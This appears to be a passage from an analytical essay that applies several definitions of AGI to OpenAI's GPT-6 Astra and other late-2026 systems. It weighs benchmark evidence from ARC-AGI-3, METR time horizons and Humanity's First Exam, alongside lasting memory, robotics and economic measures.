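ARC Prize's testing policy already covers part of this by requiring separate, labelled scores for the two harnesses and a declaration of any extra tools. But its results page lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% is from the standard harness, while GPT-6's 99.95% can only come from the adapter. A reader could easily attribute the whole difference to progress between models. GPT-6 scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

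A full report of each score would also give the number of actions, the computing cost, the number of attempts and the hours people spent preparing the system for that kind of task. For Astra, most of this could fit on one line: 99.9% on 55 unfamiliar games with general memory settings, at $342 per game. OpenAI would have to supply the preparation hours.

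## How the definitions judge the AI systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes his closing words in its title. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, began a post on X with "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

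Neither man named a test. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere around Astra, the model before it or the model after it.

Huang did have a definition in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. R&D World describes that definition as an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. His September post didn't mention the billion-dollar benchmark, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

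A week after the launch, the AGI Society replied with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It finds that nobody had yet tried Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover. The paper also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model found the proof and Astra only formalised and verified it.

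ARC Prize declined to treat Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the organization's own benchmark, as proof of AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was harsher, writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed, and said success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. But Marcus's first impression of the model, quoted by the Physics Forums user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that it looked like a genuine advance.

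Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of moving the goalposts, and notes that Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues before he turned to the ten tasks. The complaint is fair for some items, such as writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. But the list also includes mastering a new video game within hours, which many teenagers do. It mixes what Legg calls minimal AGI with what he calls full AGI, so a system that fails it may lack even minimal AGI or may lack only full AGI.

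### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest models of late 2026. Most of the evidence concerns Astra, because its launch prompted the most testing.

| Definition | Verdict | Main evidence | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and transfer | strong within a task, unproven from one task to the next | learns unfamiliar games from feedback | one frozen system in many unrelated domains, compared with a copy that keeps no memories |
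| Skill-acquisition efficiency | at human level for small games, unknown elsewhere | needs fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels | practice needed for skills that take people months |
| Universal intelligence | none possible, because the scale has no pass mark | no direct evidence | a score on any test of this type |
| Human versatility | probably not AGI | excellent mathematics, unreliable vision, doubtful lasting memory | all ten ability scores for a 2026 model |
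| Economic work | not shown | 41% on a benchmark of professional work | the share of paid work it can do without supervision |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | not shown | adapts faster than people to some tasks | time needed to overtake people on tasks that outsiders choose |

### Feedback and transfer: longer tasks, harder judgments

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it learns from feedback, but ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are limited. Every game has fixed rules and a definite end, whereas someone starting a new job has to deal with customers who change their minds.

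METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks closer to real work. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it doubles about every 3.6 months.

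A model can go wrong at many points in a 27-hour task, so finishing one probably requires noticing mistakes and changing course. This is good evidence that models use feedback over long stretches. But the tasks are mostly software, so the horizon measures the length of task models can complete in one area and gives little evidence of breadth. It also requires only a 50% success rate, which would be too low for a firm doing projects of that length for clients.

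It is harder to tell whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains why it might not. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts. No program can score the choice of a new research direction, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

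METR therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. How bad that result is depends on how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would find useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

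That improvement isn't yet evidence of transfer. A newer model may judge arguments better because coding practice taught it to reason carefully, or because its developers trained it on more philosophy. Telling these explanations apart would require two copies of one model, with only one given the extra coding practice. System Y needed the same control, and it would be very expensive for a leading model.

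### Human versatility: easy questions, wrong answers

METR's results show how hard a task models can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests them on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that share the same logic but differ in details such as names or layout.

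The Google researchers tested 18 models without tools. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, and the weakest of the 18 did far worse.

The strict score is partly low because long streaks are hard to complete even with high accuracy. A model that answered 97% of questions correctly, with errors falling at random, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in certain families of questions. Clustered errors are less worrying for someone who can learn which questions to avoid, but they count against generality because the failures include gaps in what a model can do reliably as well as occasional slips.

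The exam doesn't show that models are worse than people at easy questions. Individual testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores. People answered each question once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how they would do at 16 in a row. The selection also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it.

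Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly expected because 58% of the questions include an image, but longer reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. If a model misreads an image, reasoning longer from that misreading can't correct it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 short questions about images, also finds consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

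This matters most for the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives a tenth of its points to visual processing. The composite definition is harder to apply because Kelly and colleagues measured only the first try. An examiner could instead tell the model that its count of mugs was wrong, let it try more pictures, and see whether it improved. Poor vision is a smaller obstacle to AGI if a few corrections can fix it.

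### Why lasting learning gets a different verdict

Astra does all its learning in a game within one run. What a model works out in its *context window*, the text it can take in at once, is usually lost when the job ends unless some record survives. A system can therefore learn very well during each job and still have to start from scratch on the next one.

Suppose a model needs an hour of corrections to complete a new customs form, and ten minutes for each later form if it remembers what it learned. One hundred forms would then take 17.5 hours of corrections, compared with 100 hours if the model forgot after each form. A test that used only one form would give the same score in both cases.

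This is why the definitions can lead to different judgments of the same model. Chollet's formula resets the learner's memory before each new task, so it can't detect forgetting between tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues test memory two days later in a new session, which makes forgetting obvious. The composite definition counts both kinds of learning, but its "many domains" are hard for a model to cover if it forgets what it learned at the end of each job.

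In the Stratechery interview, Brockman says that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He regards it as a detail whether the system stores the lessons in its weights or on a scratchpad, and he is surprised at how well the scratchpad approach has worked. The version of Astra that OpenAI built for coding can also search earlier parts of a long job for information missing from its notes.

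*Physical AI*, from a team in Shanghai, takes the same view of mechanisms, which seems right for facts and procedures. A clerk who looks up the port's rule about abbreviations fills in the form as well as one who remembers it. But notes are a poor way to store some skills. People don't learn to ride a bicycle from written reminders, and a note to count the mugs twice won't help a model that sees the wrong number both times. Further training might help, but it could damage other skills.

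Notes also go out of date. Brockman says, without giving figures, that OpenAI spent much of the year writing instructions to show its models how the company does things, and that many of those instructions now make Astra's work worse because it finds better methods by itself. If he is right, Astra needs less help with each task than earlier models did, which counts in its favour under the no-rebuilding clause. It would also mean that a system relying on old notes has to recognise when to ignore them.

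OpenAI's launch tables for Astra cover dozens of benchmarks, but none appears to test whether the model does a job better in its second week than in its first. Examiners could find out in a month by giving two copies of the model real office work and letting only one keep its notes overnight. They would also check that this copy had not become worse at anything else.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

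Homes are a good test of transfer because no two kitchens are alike. The best-known result is still from π0.5, the robot-control model tested in homes that were not in its training data. The Shanghai team would call this direct transfer. The test doesn't show that the robot would get better at working in a new home after a month there.

*Physical AI*, published in October 2026, still describes the field's task as moving from narrow automation towards more general machines, with "Physical AGI" as the eventual goal. It also treats learning on the job as an open problem with a complication that software doesn't have, because a robot's body changes. If a gripper gradually loosens and the robot learns to squeeze harder, its success rate may stay flat for months. An examiner would miss the adaptation, and the owner might not notice the worn part until it broke. A fair test would record the hardware's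 condition along with the score.

How much robots matter depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily movement, so Astra's inability to open a drawer doesn't count against it under either definition. The composite definition leaves the choice of domains to whoever applies it. Anyone who includes housework can't combine π0.5's tidying with Astra's theorems, because π0.5 and Astra are different systems and neither has learned the other's work. The AGI Society gave the same reason about Navier–Stokes.

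### Efficiency, work and adaptable intelligence

By Chollet's threshold, which ARC Prize also uses, an AGI must learn as efficiently as people do. Astra does so on ARC-AGI-3, if we measure efficiency by how few actions it takes. Human testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, so they learned each game, or gave up on it, in about ten minutes. Learning to read an X-ray or run a restaurant takes years, and we don't know how Astra compares with people at learning skills that take that long.

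Others would also count a system's training. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn better. A model trained on much of the internet falls far short of that standard. Chollet's formula falls between these views because it counts only the relevant training.

Universal intelligence can't settle the matter either, since a score for Astra would have no pass mark to meet.

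The definition in OpenAI's charter is about professional work. OpenAI reports that Astra beats every other model in its comparison on two tests of such work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. These are strong results, but they don't show what share of the economy's work Astra can do. OpenAI has its own test of economic work, which the blog Tech Trenches notes was missing from the launch materials.

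The same blog reports that in April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract so that revenue-sharing payments no longer end when OpenAI reaches AGI. That removes one financial reason to argue over the term, but Huang still has one because his company sells AI chips.

The economist Basil Halperin would look for signs of AGI in interest rates. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, so an economy expected to grow by 10% a year should have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of this to spending on AI infrastructure. But he cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that found long-term government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases.

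This is evidence about what investors expect. It would not reflect a very general system that firms were slow to adopt, but it would reflect a narrow one that made a great deal of money. Halperin's other evidence is more direct. He asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, so it did not replace much labour.

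Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence sets the strictest standard. A model would fail it if there were even one ordinary task that the model never learned to do better than people. Misreading pictures and designing useless evaluations are plausible examples, but both are failures on a first attempt. Because the definition is based on adaptation, they would count against a model only if they persisted after practice.

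### Why people disagree more as AI improves

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a destination whose borders matter only when one gets near. A traveller leaving Sydney for London needs only a rough heading, and whether Croydon counts as London doesn't matter until about half an hour before she arrives.

Every definition in the table would have put Deep Blue a long way from AGI, so it made little practical difference which one people had in mind. Astra satisfies parts of several definitions and fails or lacks evidence on others, so people who used to agree now disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks models reached AGI as soon as they had language, because he sees language as a task that gives access to all the others. Goertzel told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

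It also offers a kinder explanation than moving goalposts, which is that some people are only now working out where they would draw the line because they never needed to before. Others, such as Wang in 1995 and Chollet in 2019, had already published definitions and didn't have to change them to doubt that a language model qualifies.

But the comparison with London understates the importance of the early disagreement. Everyone agrees on roughly where London is, even if its borders are vague, whereas the definitions of AGI point in somewhat different directions. A team that wants high scores on a list of human tasks may build Archive, while a team that wants fast learning may build Apprentice. Wang's warning that a definition sets a research goal therefore applies from the start of research.

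Irving's comparison also suggests that the argument should fade once AI is well past the border, as nobody standing in Trafalgar Square wonders whether she has reached London. That will happen only if the weak abilities catch up. If a model could still prove theorems ten years from now but retained nothing from each job after it ended, it would clearly meet some definitions and fail others, and people could disagree about it indefinitely.
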